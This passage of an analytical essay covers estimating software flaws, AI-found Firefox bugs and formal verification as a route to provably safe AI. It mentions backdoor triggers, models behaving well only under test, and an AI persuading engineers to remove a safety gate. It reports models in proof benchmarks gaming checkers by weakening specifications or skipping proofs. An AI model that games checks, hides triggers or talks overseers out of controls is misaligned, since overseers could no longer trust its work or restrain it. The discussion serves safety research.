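The program has 400 flaws, twice the estimate, and 260 remain instead of 60. The estimate is too low because easy flaws make up 60% of the first team's list but only 20% of the program's flaws. The second team therefore found 40% of the flaws on the list but only 20% of those in the whole program. The more the flaws vary in difficulty, the larger the error tends to be. If the program also contained 1,000 flaws that neither team had any means of finding, the teams' results and the estimate would be the same.

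The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the networking code and the other on graphics, their lists will hardly overlap. But two teams with similar training and tools will usually find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low. This overlap may explain the disagreement about p. Rescorla suggested that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while a large remainder hardly shrinks. People who hunt flaws would then often find the same ones even though most of the flaws were still there.

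### What changed in 2026

Until recently, finding the hard flaws required experts, who were scarce. Companies also used automatic tools, mainly fuzzing, which means running a program on vast numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. But fuzzing reaches some parts of a program much better than others, and experts found what it missed by reading the code and reasoning about it.

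In February 2026 Mozilla began using AI models for that kind of reasoning. It fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 that April. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, and it fixed 423 in April 2026.

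Mozilla's engineers gave each copy of the model a file, told it that the file contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and write a test that triggered it. The model could run its tests, so it could discard guesses that didn't work. Earlier models had produced too many false reports for the method to be practical. One of the genuine bugs was 15 years old and another was 20. People still had to check and fix the bugs, and more than 100 contributed code.

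SecurityWeek cautioned at the time that bug totals like this one can include bugs in code that nobody could exploit. Mozilla later reported that 180 of the 271 bugs were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It generally rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes, without building an attack, and an attacker would usually need to combine several bugs to take over a computer. Even so, Mozilla had missed at least 180 serious bugs after searching this code for years with good tools.

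Unknown flaws also turned up in other well-tested software. eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* reports that the model found thousands of them in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. That bug must date from about 1999, so it went unreported for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. One bug doesn't refute their finding that reports were declining, but hard-to-find flaws like this one make estimates of how many remain too low.

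The Firefox work also produced some of the best evidence for Errata Security's argument. Researchers had earlier escaped several times from the browser's sandbox, the restricted process in which it runs each website, by tampering with shared objects called prototypes. Mozilla changed the browser so that nobody could alter those objects by default, rather than repairing each case separately. When its engineers read the logs of the AI searches, they saw the model try this route many times and fail, so a defence prompted by a few reported attacks had also stopped attempts nobody had reported.

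### When repair catches up

Mozilla concluded that Firefox's defects are finite and that defenders can now "finally find them all". It reasoned that flaws only experts can find favour the attacker, who can spend months of expensive labour looking for one, while the defender has to look for all of them. If a machine can find the same flaws cheaply, the defender can afford to do that.

The invented program with 400 flaws shows why cheap searching matters so much. Suppose its owner repairs all 140 flaws that the two teams found, leaving 8 easy ones and 252 hard ones. An attacker as good as the second team, searching afresh, would still expect to find about 30. The owner would have to repeat a search of that quality 31 more times, repairing everything it found, before he could expect to find fewer than one. Few owners could pay for 31 more teams of experts, but 31 more runs of a machine might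 be affordable. (The calculation assumes that each run has a fresh chance of finding each flaw. A model with a blind spot may miss the same flaws every time.)

The attacker can use machines too. If he searches 31 times, he will probably find most of the ten or so flaws that are left. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had confirmed that the same model could carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself. Anthropic had at first restricted it to a small group of organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. This helps those organisations for as long as their lead lasts. The defender has to search at least as well as the attacker and before he does.

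She also has to get the repairs to users. Rescorla noted that many machines stay vulnerable for months after a patch comes out, and that attackers were rumoured to study patches to find the flaws being fixed. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. Faster patching would lower C in Rescorla's inequality, which would strengthen the case for reporting flaws at all.

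New code is another obstacle. If developers add ten flaws a month and the defender finds and fixes 5% of the existing flaws each month, the total settles at 200, the point at which she also removes ten a month. If better tools let her find and fix 50% a month, it settles at 20. The total never reaches zero while developers keep adding flaws, so it helps to catch new ones before release. Mozilla plans to have its models examine each change as programmers submit it.

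Finally, the system has to be bounded, meaning that the search can cover the ways it might fail. Mozilla believes Firefox qualifies, because its designers built it in modules that people can reason about, and because the model had found nothing that an outstanding human researcher could not have found. The second reason is weak, because it covers only the bugs that the model found. Two weeks after its announcement, Mozilla said that Firefox still had undiscovered bugs. It also warned that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws may multiply faster than anyone can find them.

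Repair has the best chance of catching up in a small program that rarely changes, if the owner can search it thoroughly before attackers do and update every copy. Firefox is large and changes constantly, but Mozilla can search each change, and most copies update themselves. In a 2008 test, Errata Security found a machine still running Windows 95, whose code no longer changed but which Microsoft had stopped repairing years before.

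## The case for designs that are proved safe

Repairing flaws leaves a defender with an estimate of how many remain. Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification, which rules out every flaw that could break the specification, whether or not anyone has looked for it. The defender still has to write the specification, but supporters of verification say she can describe what the program should do without listing the attacks she wants to exclude.

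### Why a proof covers attacks that nobody listed

Chlipala observed in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* that proving almost any theorem about a program's behaviour rules out the most common security flaws. His example is a program that uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest path through a network. One could prove that it returns a shortest path, that it returns a path, or only that it returns a list of points in the network. If a buffer overflow lets an attacker run his own instructions, all three theorems are false, because he could make the program return anything.

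*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* turns this into a general argument, using the example of the Internet service that adds positive numbers. The weaker of the service's two specifications requires only that every output be positive.

1. The specification forbids at least one thing that the computer could do. Here it forbids answering zero.
2. Suppose a flaw lets an attacker run his own code inside the service. He can then make it do anything the programming language can express, so he can make it answer zero.
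3. In that case there is an input, namely the message carrying his code, on which the service breaks its specification.
4. The proof shows that there is no such input. So the service does not have the flaw.

The proof shows that an attacker can't make the service answer zero. A real attacker would have no use for a zero, and would probably want to send spam or attack other computers. But the proof shows that he can't do that by running his own code either, because if he could run his own code, he could also make the service answer zero.

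None of the four steps depends on how the code gets in, so they apply to buffer overflows, to database commands typed into a web form, and to scripts planted in a page for someone else's browser to run. A specification in effect applies default deny to everything a program does, so a proof finished before anyone had thought of stitching together fragments of a program's own instructions would have excluded that attack too.

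The essay extends the argument to attackers who tamper with stored data or sensor readings. Either the data don't affect anything important, or changing them would let the attacker push the program outside its specification, which the proof rules out. The essay also considers an online shopping agent with a bug that makes it keep repeating the last order. A specification that allows only orders the user has approved would exclude the bug. So would one that only requires the agent to stay within the user's credit limit, because the proof has to cover the case where the repeated order is enormous.

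### What the argument assumes

The specification must forbid something the attacker could cause. A weak specification excludes only attacks that give the attacker a great deal of control. For example, a mistake in the adding service might make it sometimes reply with a number from elsewhere in its memory, such as another customer's account number. The service would leak the secret but still meet the weak specification, because the account number is positive. The stronger specification, which requires the exact sum, also excludes this mistake.

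Even the stronger specification does not cover how long the service takes to answer. Chlipala points to Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors that recovered secrets by timing how quickly the machine fetched data from memory. A program can compute every answer correctly and still leak secrets through its timing. He proposes adding timing to the specification, but somebody has to realise that it matters. Likewise, a proof would not have protected the British bank if its specification had copied the faulty design of the cash machines.

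The proof must also cover the machine that runs the program. A theorem about source code is no protection if the compiler mistranslates the code or the processor runs it incorrectly. Chlipala therefore wants proofs to run "end to end", from the program down to the hardware. A processor's manual, which describes what each instruction does, is long and often contains errors, so a formal version of it may contain errors too. Chlipala points out that if engineers verify the program and the processor together, a serious error in the formal manual would stop the proof from going through, and they would find it. The final theorem would describe only the bytes that go in and the bytes that come out, so the engineers would no longer have to trust the manual. They would still have to trust the outer specification, the proof checker and their description of the lowest layer of hardware.

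These assumptions are narrower than "we have thought of every attack", and people can examine them one at a time, as Yudkowsky recommended.

### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want to use proofs against a much stronger adversary, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They expect every AGI to be as good at breaking into computers as the best human hackers are today, and some people to use AGIs maliciously.

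Proponents of designs that are proved safe start from the observation that no intelligence, however great, can do what is provably impossible. Searching better helps an attacker only if at least one of the available actions does harm.

They next argue that checking a proof is far easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching. But if a stranger suggests a pair, one multiplication is enough to confirm 83 and 97 or rule out 81 and 99, whether or not the stranger is honest.

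Formal proofs work in the same way. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. If each symbol could take only two values, there would be 2²⁰⁰ strings of length 200. Splitting the problem into two parts, each with a proof of length 100, would leave only 2¹⁰⁰ + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ strings to search. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to become good at finding such splits, as human programmers already do when they divide up a program. To check a finished proof, a computer only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. One proof checker is about 300 lines long, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

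Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998, makes it possible to use software from an author nobody trusts. The software comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The owner of a computer states the specification, and the author, who may be an AI, sends a program and a proof. The computer runs the program only if the owner's checker finds that the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but never the checker. People would decide the specification, with AI helping them to notice what they had left out.

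An attacker can avoid a check by running his program on a computer that doesn't perform it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose hardware that won't run any program without a valid proof, and a global standard requiring manufacturers of powerful hardware to build it that way. Other devices would check a formal set of rules before each physical action, and would erase their secret keys if somebody tried to open them.

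They apply this to a terrorist group that wants an AGI to design a virus and drones to spread it. The AI that designs molecules would need a proof that its design was safe for people. The chips would not run an uncertified AI, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. Any one of these checks could stop the attack. They propose protecting nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

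Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, to discover methods, and then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof. They mostly do not want to prove things about the networks themselves, because a network consists of a huge number of numerical settings adjusted during training, and they consider its workings too messy to verify. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who works out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. We would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer.

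Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into code. He and Omohundro had earlier conceded that an AI might need to be an AGI to do this for all its knowledge, and that by then it might be too late. The plan also needs a specification for each method. It is fairly clear what it means for a rocket to dock safely, but much less clear what should be proved about a program that recognises pedestrians.

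Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only route to controllable AGI. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so if a safety property holds for it, a proof exists, even if it has to go through every case. If no proof exists, then some case violates the property, and a powerful AGI may find it. This is correct, but a proof can exist without anyone having found it, so an unproved system can be safe. Dijkstra's multiplier, for example, may have been right for every pair of numbers, although nobody could have checked them all. But the users of an unproved system lack a good reason to believe it is safe, and Tegmark and Omohundro add that a clever adversary can fabricate evidence other than proof.

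### Guaranteed safe AI

A year later, Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a broader proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods for giving an AI system a quantitative guarantee of safety. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro's original plan, these methods don't require replacing the neural network. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works if something else checks what it does.

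Each method has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Ordinary program verification relates inputs to outputs, but whether an output hurts anyone depends on what happens next in the world.
- A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It refers to things in the world model, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian.
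- A verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Under their definition, an AI system is guaranteed safe if these components meet three conditions. The specification must express the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model must include every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and err on the side of caution where possible.

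The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification. A weaker one is a proof that, according to the model, the probability of a violation is no higher than some limit, such as one in a million per year. Weaker still is an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as the verifier does more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests and fuzzing are at levels 1 to 5. At level 8 the verifier can measure how much of the system's range of behaviour it has not yet covered, at level 9 it can prove a limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. They want level 8 or above for strong guarantees.

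Advocates of provably safe designs have several reasons for thinking that tests alone are not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Even if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, the results are reliable only if future conditions resemble past ones. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, its failure rate on similar roads is probably low, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

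Tests are weak evidence of very low failure rates, even if nothing changes between testing and use. A car that fails on average once per million miles has about a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of completing a million-mile test without failing. To rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three million failure-free miles. To rule out a rate of one failure per billion miles, the tester would need about three billion.

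Dalrymple and colleagues would keep testing as one safeguard among several. They recommend combining methods that need few resources and are available now with ambitious ones that may come later, and they invoke defence in depth themselves. They compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of mathematical models, but bridge engineers mostly use models to calculate safety margins and rarely face an opponent looking for a load they didn't consider.

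### A controller that stays in a safe region

Engineers already prove that some controllers will keep a drone or a robot inside a safe region. A hypothetical water tank shows how such a proof works when the controller is an AI that nobody understands.

A town wants its tank to hold between 10 and 90 cubic metres of water at all times. Every minute, an AI chooses how much to pump in, from 0 to 8 cubic metres, and the townspeople draw out between 0 and 5. If x is the level now, u the amount pumped in and d the amount drawn out, the level a minute later is

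x + u − d, where 0 ≤ u ≤ 8 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 5.

This equation, with its limits, is the world model. The specification is that the level always stays between 10 and 90. The engineers put a simple gate between the AI and the pump. The gate accepts the AI's choice only if the level would stay in range however much water people draw, which means that

- x + u ≤ 90, in case nobody draws any water, and
- x + u − 5 ≥ 10, in case everybody draws as much as possible.

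If the choice fails either test, the gate replaces it with the nearest amount that passes both. At a level of 12, for example, the AI might choose to pump in 1. The level could then fall to 8, so the gate pumps in 3 instead.

The engineers must show that the gate can always find an acceptable amount. If the level is 82 or below, pumping in 8 works, because the new level is at most 90 and at least 10 + 8 − 5 = 13. If the level is between 82 and 90, pumping in nothing works, because the new level is at most 90 and at least 77. So if the level is in the safe region at the start of a minute, it is also there at the end. A tank that starts in the safe region therefore stays there for ever.

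The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses, so the water level would stay in range even if the AI were badly trained or trying to flood the town. The proof also covers every pattern of demand within the limits, including one chosen by somebody opening and closing taps to cause as much trouble as possible. A test using ten years of water records would cover only the patterns in those records.

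Trying to prove a design safe can also expose a bad one. If the pump could deliver only 4 cubic metres a minute, the gate would have no acceptable option at a level of 10, because the level could fall to 9. The engineers could not promise safety for ever, but starting from a level of 50 they could promise it for 40 minutes, since the level can fall by at most 1 a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limited promises of this kind. The AI would run for a fixed period and then hand over to a safe backup unless the verifier approved another period.

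The world model might also be wrong. A burst main could drain more than 5 cubic metres in a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the chance that the model fails is at most ε in each step, whatever happened before, a system with a proof of safety stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is one in a million per minute. The tank stays in range for a day (1,440 minutes) with probability at least 99.86%. Over a year (525,600 minutes), the guarantee falls to 59%. To guarantee 99% for a year, the engineers would have to show that the model fails no more than about once in 52 million minutes. The formula works for accidents if somebody can measure ε, but it doesn't help against a saboteur who can burst the main whenever he likes. Critics of the whole approach also think most of the danger lies outside the model.

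### Two different aims

Supporters of safety proofs often discuss two projects together. One is to protect computers, laboratories and power stations from attack, including attack by AI. The other is to prove that an AI system will itself behave safely. Tegmark and Omohundro want both and propose many of the same tools for each, but protecting those targets would not prove that an AI system behaves safely.

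To protect a computer, the defender treats the AI as another outsider who may send any message, so she doesn't need to know what it wants or how it thinks. The specification is also fairly short. Tegmark and Omohundro think it quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates programs from C into a safer language. The specification is that the new program does the same as the old one without certain kinds of flaw, and the world model describes little more than the program's inputs and what an attacker can do.

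Proving an AI's conduct safe requires a description of everything it might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate. Its world model would have to predict how the climate responds to each intervention, and its specification would have to define a healthy ecosystem. They acknowledge that even "never give harmful advice" is very hard to formalise for a chatbot, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what harm is.

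Suppose the town proves that nobody without credentials can get into the computer that runs its pumps. The proof protects the pumps from an outside AI but doesn't restrain the AI that operates them, because that AI has credentials. The gate restrains only what that AI does with the pumps. If the AI can also e-mail the town's engineers and persuade them to remove the gate, the proof about water levels no longer applies.

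*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* could encourage the same confusion, because it describes a path to powerful AI systems "that will resist being subverted". This means that an outsider could not take over the AI's software by injecting code. An AI that nobody has hijacked may still do harm, and the essay says that its argument leaves much of AI alignment unsolved, since people would probably give a superintelligent system too much freedom for a concise specification to cover.

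### Can machines write the proofs?

Verification has always been expensive because experts had to write the proofs. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that AI was changing this. In what he calls "vericoding", a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. AI models succeeded on 82% of vericoding tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in automatic prover, and the Rust tasks used a similar prover called Verus. In Lean, the author usually has to spell out more of the proof.

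The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding*, for which Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and tried nine models on a large selection of them. They counted a task as solved if at least one model solved it, usually within five attempts. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes, they found that the programs met their specifications, but roughly 9% of those specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

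Tegmark also said that success at the easier task of proving a finished program correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% was for one model, but the 96% again combines the results of several. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, which is still a large improvement.

By 2026 models could handle much larger tasks. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 43 software projects, each with several interdependent parts, containing 2,705 specifications in total. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, wrote and fully verified 27 of the projects within 90 minutes each. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but *Vero* counts only complete projects, because a single unproved specification may hide the flaw an attacker needs. Ten of the projects were too hard for every model tested. Most failures were on specifications that required the model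 to discover a fact about the whole project and build a series of smaller proofs on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what the best systems can do now.

When models could choose the program as well as the proof, they sometimes replaced a fast but complicated method with a slow, simple one that was easier to verify. In the five cases that Ye and colleagues identified, the models proved all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 when they had to verify the original method. The new programs were correct, but users might not accept the loss of speed.

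Other results from 2026 vary with the task. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 statements that experts had already formulated for the Coq proof system. It proved every one, including all 318 in a collection where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports a harder test, using statements about newly generated Rust programs. Its prover solved nearly everything in the established tests but only 1,054 of the 2,000 new statements. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code, with human review, verified more than thirty algorithms from the scientific literature, some of them difficult.

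These results support Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast that machines would soon write proofs that used to need experts. They don't show that machines can verify an operating system or a browser on demand, and in most of them the specification already existed. A wrong specification is also easy to miss. Ye and colleagues checked theirs by hand but missed several errors until they let the models submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it.

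The tests also provide a small example of a search for ways around a defence. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for models that told the checker to accept a claim without proof, or that replaced the specification with one that is always true. Ye and colleagues rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unfinished specifications as cheating. One trick they guard against uses a Lean feature that lets a programmer supply a separate version of a function for the computer to run, so the proof doesn't cover the version that runs.

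The tricks they describe change what the model has to prove, what it may assume, or what the computer runs afterwards. None of them makes the checker accept an invalid step. Ye and colleagues stop some of them by default deny, letting models edit only marked parts of the files and use only approved axioms. For others, they use rules that detect known tricks and a second AI model that looks for suspicious code. So part of the system around the checker still needs a list of attacks, although the checker itself does not.

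### What became of ARIA's programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) set out the programme's research area and proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs.

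The programme began with the second aim. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, while a "gatekeeper" checked the AI's decisions against a world model and a safety specification. ARIA hoped that successful examples would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

In November 2025 it cancelled a planned £18 million award to develop specialised AI to operate this system. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, because power grids and water systems now use the Internet to send signals that once travelled along dedicated wires.

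Ammann, the new programme director, gave a second reason in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, writing that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to tools that help AI agents write specifications, models and proofs, and help people check them. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, human reviewers will need to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Cybersecurity became the first application, and energy, transport and medical devices may follow.

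In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its portfolio and moved the research area into a larger one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says that the original remit continues in full and that the change affected no active funding. The more important changes came earlier, when the programme stopped trying to establish gatekeepers as the standard way to deploy powerful AI and turned mainly to protecting infrastructure. It still partly pursues the original aim, since its tools should also handle systems that contain neural networks, such as an AI controller with a verified monitor and backup.

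On 4 September 2026 ARIA opened a new call for teams to build security-critical software for real use, with AI doing much of the proving. ARIA's planned spending includes £10 million for a rolling call that Safeguarded AI shares with another programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, each team must state its threat model and assumptions, and work in eight-week cycles. A separate red team will then attack every system the teams verify.

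## The objection that a proof covers a model and not the world

A red team attacking a verified system will do better to examine the proof's assumptions, such as those about the hardware, the people who run the system, and what an attacker can do. It has little to gain from looking for a mistake in a machine-checked proof. Many engineers who use formal verification object to the stronger claims for it because the proofs depend on such assumptions.

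Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on random inputs and can also verify some programs. He turned down an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he thought it too enthusiastic about verification and too dismissive of other approaches.

### From property to reality

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes four levels. A property is something that should always or never be true. A specification describes what the system does, and an implementation is the program that does it. Below them is reality, which is what people care about. He says the gap between each level and the next is a serious difficulty for formal methods.

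For the town's water tank, the property is that the level stays between 10 and 90 cubic metres. The specification is the two tests the gate applies to the AI's choices, the implementation is the code in the pump controller, and reality is the water in the tank.

The specification may fail to ensure the property, as it would if the pump were too weak to keep up with demand. The code may depart from the specification, perhaps because a programmer measured the inflow in litres and the level in cubic metres. Even if the code is perfect, the real tank may not behave as the model assumes. If the level sensor sticks at 50, the gate will keep letting the AI add no water until the tank is dry.

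A proof can deal with the weak pump and the mixed-up units, but it cannot show that the sensor works. Nor can it show that the engineers chose the right property to prove, since a tank filled to the correct level could still contain poison.

Hatfield-Dodds therefore thinks that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem without solving it. Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they worked directly on a threat model, asking what people are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen. But moving the problem can be progress if the model is easier to check than the system. The town can check its model of the tank, which is one line of arithmetic, far more easily than it can check an AI. Much of the disagreement is about how often this is the case.

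### What a proof assures

In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) distinguish a proof, which is a deduction about a model, from a claim about the world such as "this computer is secure", which needs support from observation. An attack on the computer can refute the claim without invalidating the proof.

One example is row-hammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses the same rows of memory until bits flip in adjacent rows. Formal models of computers usually assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. That assumption is false on a machine vulnerable to row-hammer, so a true theorem about the model gives little assurance about the machine.

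Spectre, one of the timing attacks described earlier, shows how reasonable a false assumption of this kind can look. Suppose a piece of code fetches item *i* from a list only if *i* is less than the length of the list. One could model the processor's cache, its small fast memory, and prove that the code affects only the parts of the cache that can hold the list and the code's other variables. It has been known since January 2018 that this can be false, because many processors guess the result of the test and start fetching before they know it. They may then load something from beyond the end of the list and leave a trace in the cache. Modellers can now include this guessing, but Murray and van Oorschot point out that they may have to include some other exotic feature next year.

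Assumptions can also be hard to find. One formal model of an ARM processor runs to about 7,000 lines. The manufacturer's manual calls some behaviour "unpredictable", but the model treats it like an error. Murray and van Oorschot judged this discrepancy harmless for the theorem in question, but they had to read the definitions very carefully to find it.

Even the theorem can be hard to understand. The best-known verified system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof of functional correctness, meaning that it computes exactly what its specification says for every input. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to lecture on it. In 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project said on its website that the proofs do not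 guarantee this.

Proofs are still useful despite this objection, and Murray himself worked on the seL4 proofs. Klein, another member of the team, explained in 2009 that the proof removes 7,500 lines of C code from consideration and leaves the assumptions. For an attacker, he wrote, "this is where you would have to look". A defender can likewise spend her time on those assumptions instead of the code.

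Other methods depend on assumptions too. Someone who relies on fuzzing assumes that the program in use will never reach a state it did not reach during the tests, which is false for almost any real program. Murray and van Oorschot treat whether a proof's assumptions hold as a different kind of problem, and think it naive to expect them all to hold in a large project. The seL4 team, for example, had warned in print that its model might omit parts of a processor through which programs could leak information, and Anna Lyons found such a leak within a month.

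Proving a system secure can also require changing it. The seL4 theorem about information leaks applies only if the owner stops devices from interrupting running programs, which many owners can't do. Two cryptographers added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that standard proof techniques would work. Their proof therefore covers a different protocol from the one people use. Murray and van Oorschot suspect that some assurance remains when one assumption in a long list fails, but they know of no way to measure how much.

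The objection dates back to at least 1979, when De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked program verification. Murray and van Oorschot credit them with noticing that proofs about software need far more assumptions than proofs in pure mathematics, and that the word "proof" therefore misleads people. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical object, but that logic alone establishes nothing about a program running on a physical machine, because the running program is part of the causal world.

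### The experience of cryptographers

Cryptographers have been proving their designs secure since the 1970s, so their record is some guide to what goes wrong. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) starts with an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone who could break it could also factor a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but there is no known fast method for ordinary computers.

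Ron Rivest soon noticed that the scheme becomes much easier to break if the attacker can trick the user into decrypting a message the attacker chose. A toy version with *n* = 77 shows why. People encrypt a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by 77.

1. The attacker picks 10. Its square is 100, which leaves 23, and he asks the user to decrypt 23.
2. Four numbers have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The user can find them because she knows the primes. She doesn't know which one he picked, so suppose she sends back 45.
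3. The attacker subtracts his own number and gets 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so he now knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can read everything she receives.

If she had sent 32, he would have got 22 and found the factor 11. The other two answers would not have helped him, so each attempt works half the time. Rabin's theorem was correct, but the model left out an attacker who could ask the user for help. The attack depends on the theorem, because she was solving exactly the problem that it links to factoring.

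MIRI gives other examples. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early form of the widely used RSA system by studying the error messages it returned when he sent it faulty data. Other attackers have recovered secrets by measuring how much power a device uses. Some published proofs were also wrong. In 2007 cryptographers introduced a "provably secure" signature scheme, which others broke two years later because a four-page proof contained an unnoticed mistake. Machine checking would probably have caught that mistake, but it would not have revealed Rivest's trick to Rabin.

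Wei Dai, who had worked on provable security, was pessimistic about proving AI safe. Cryptographers still sometimes choose the wrong formal definition of "secure" after decades of practice on fairly simple concepts. A definition of "safe" for an advanced AI would be much harder to get right, and he doubted that researchers would have decades to correct it. Omohundro replied that people should begin with narrower goals, such as rules for banking and voting systems that provably resist stated classes of attack. Dai found this more feasible, but pointed out that it would do nothing about threats such as biological weapons designed with AI, and so could not replace a pause in AI development.

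MIRI still wanted proofs, for a reason Yudkowsky had given in 2005. If the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. An informal argument gets less reliable with every step, like the system with thousands of independent routes described earlier. A proof removes this large source of error, but not errors in the definitions.

### Mars, motorways and DNA

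Andrew Dickson made the fullest version of the engineering objection in 2024. He observed that proving a drone could never hurt anybody would be worth a lot of money, with or without advanced AI, yet no drone, car or DNA synthesiser comes with such a proof. He concluded that we should doubt any claim that one is within reach.

The engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to show that its landing software would not fail through its own bugs. They did not prove that the rover would land, or that a short circuit would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure, and about half of all Mars missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

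Makers of driverless cars also use verification, and they have a strong incentive to take it further. But the models inside the cars roughly approximate the road, and the proofs cover only those models.

Harm from DNA is even harder to model. Dickson argued that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to people is to simulate the virus and a human body together for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need data on its starting state. Researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes. Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models and data. Results so far fit this, as AI has become much better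 at proving things while errors in specifications have stayed common.

He also asked how a buyer would know that her machine matches the one described in the proof. Its chips might contain a defect or a back door, and a complete inspection would mean taking it apart. If the product is a chatbot running on somebody else's computer, she can't inspect it at all.

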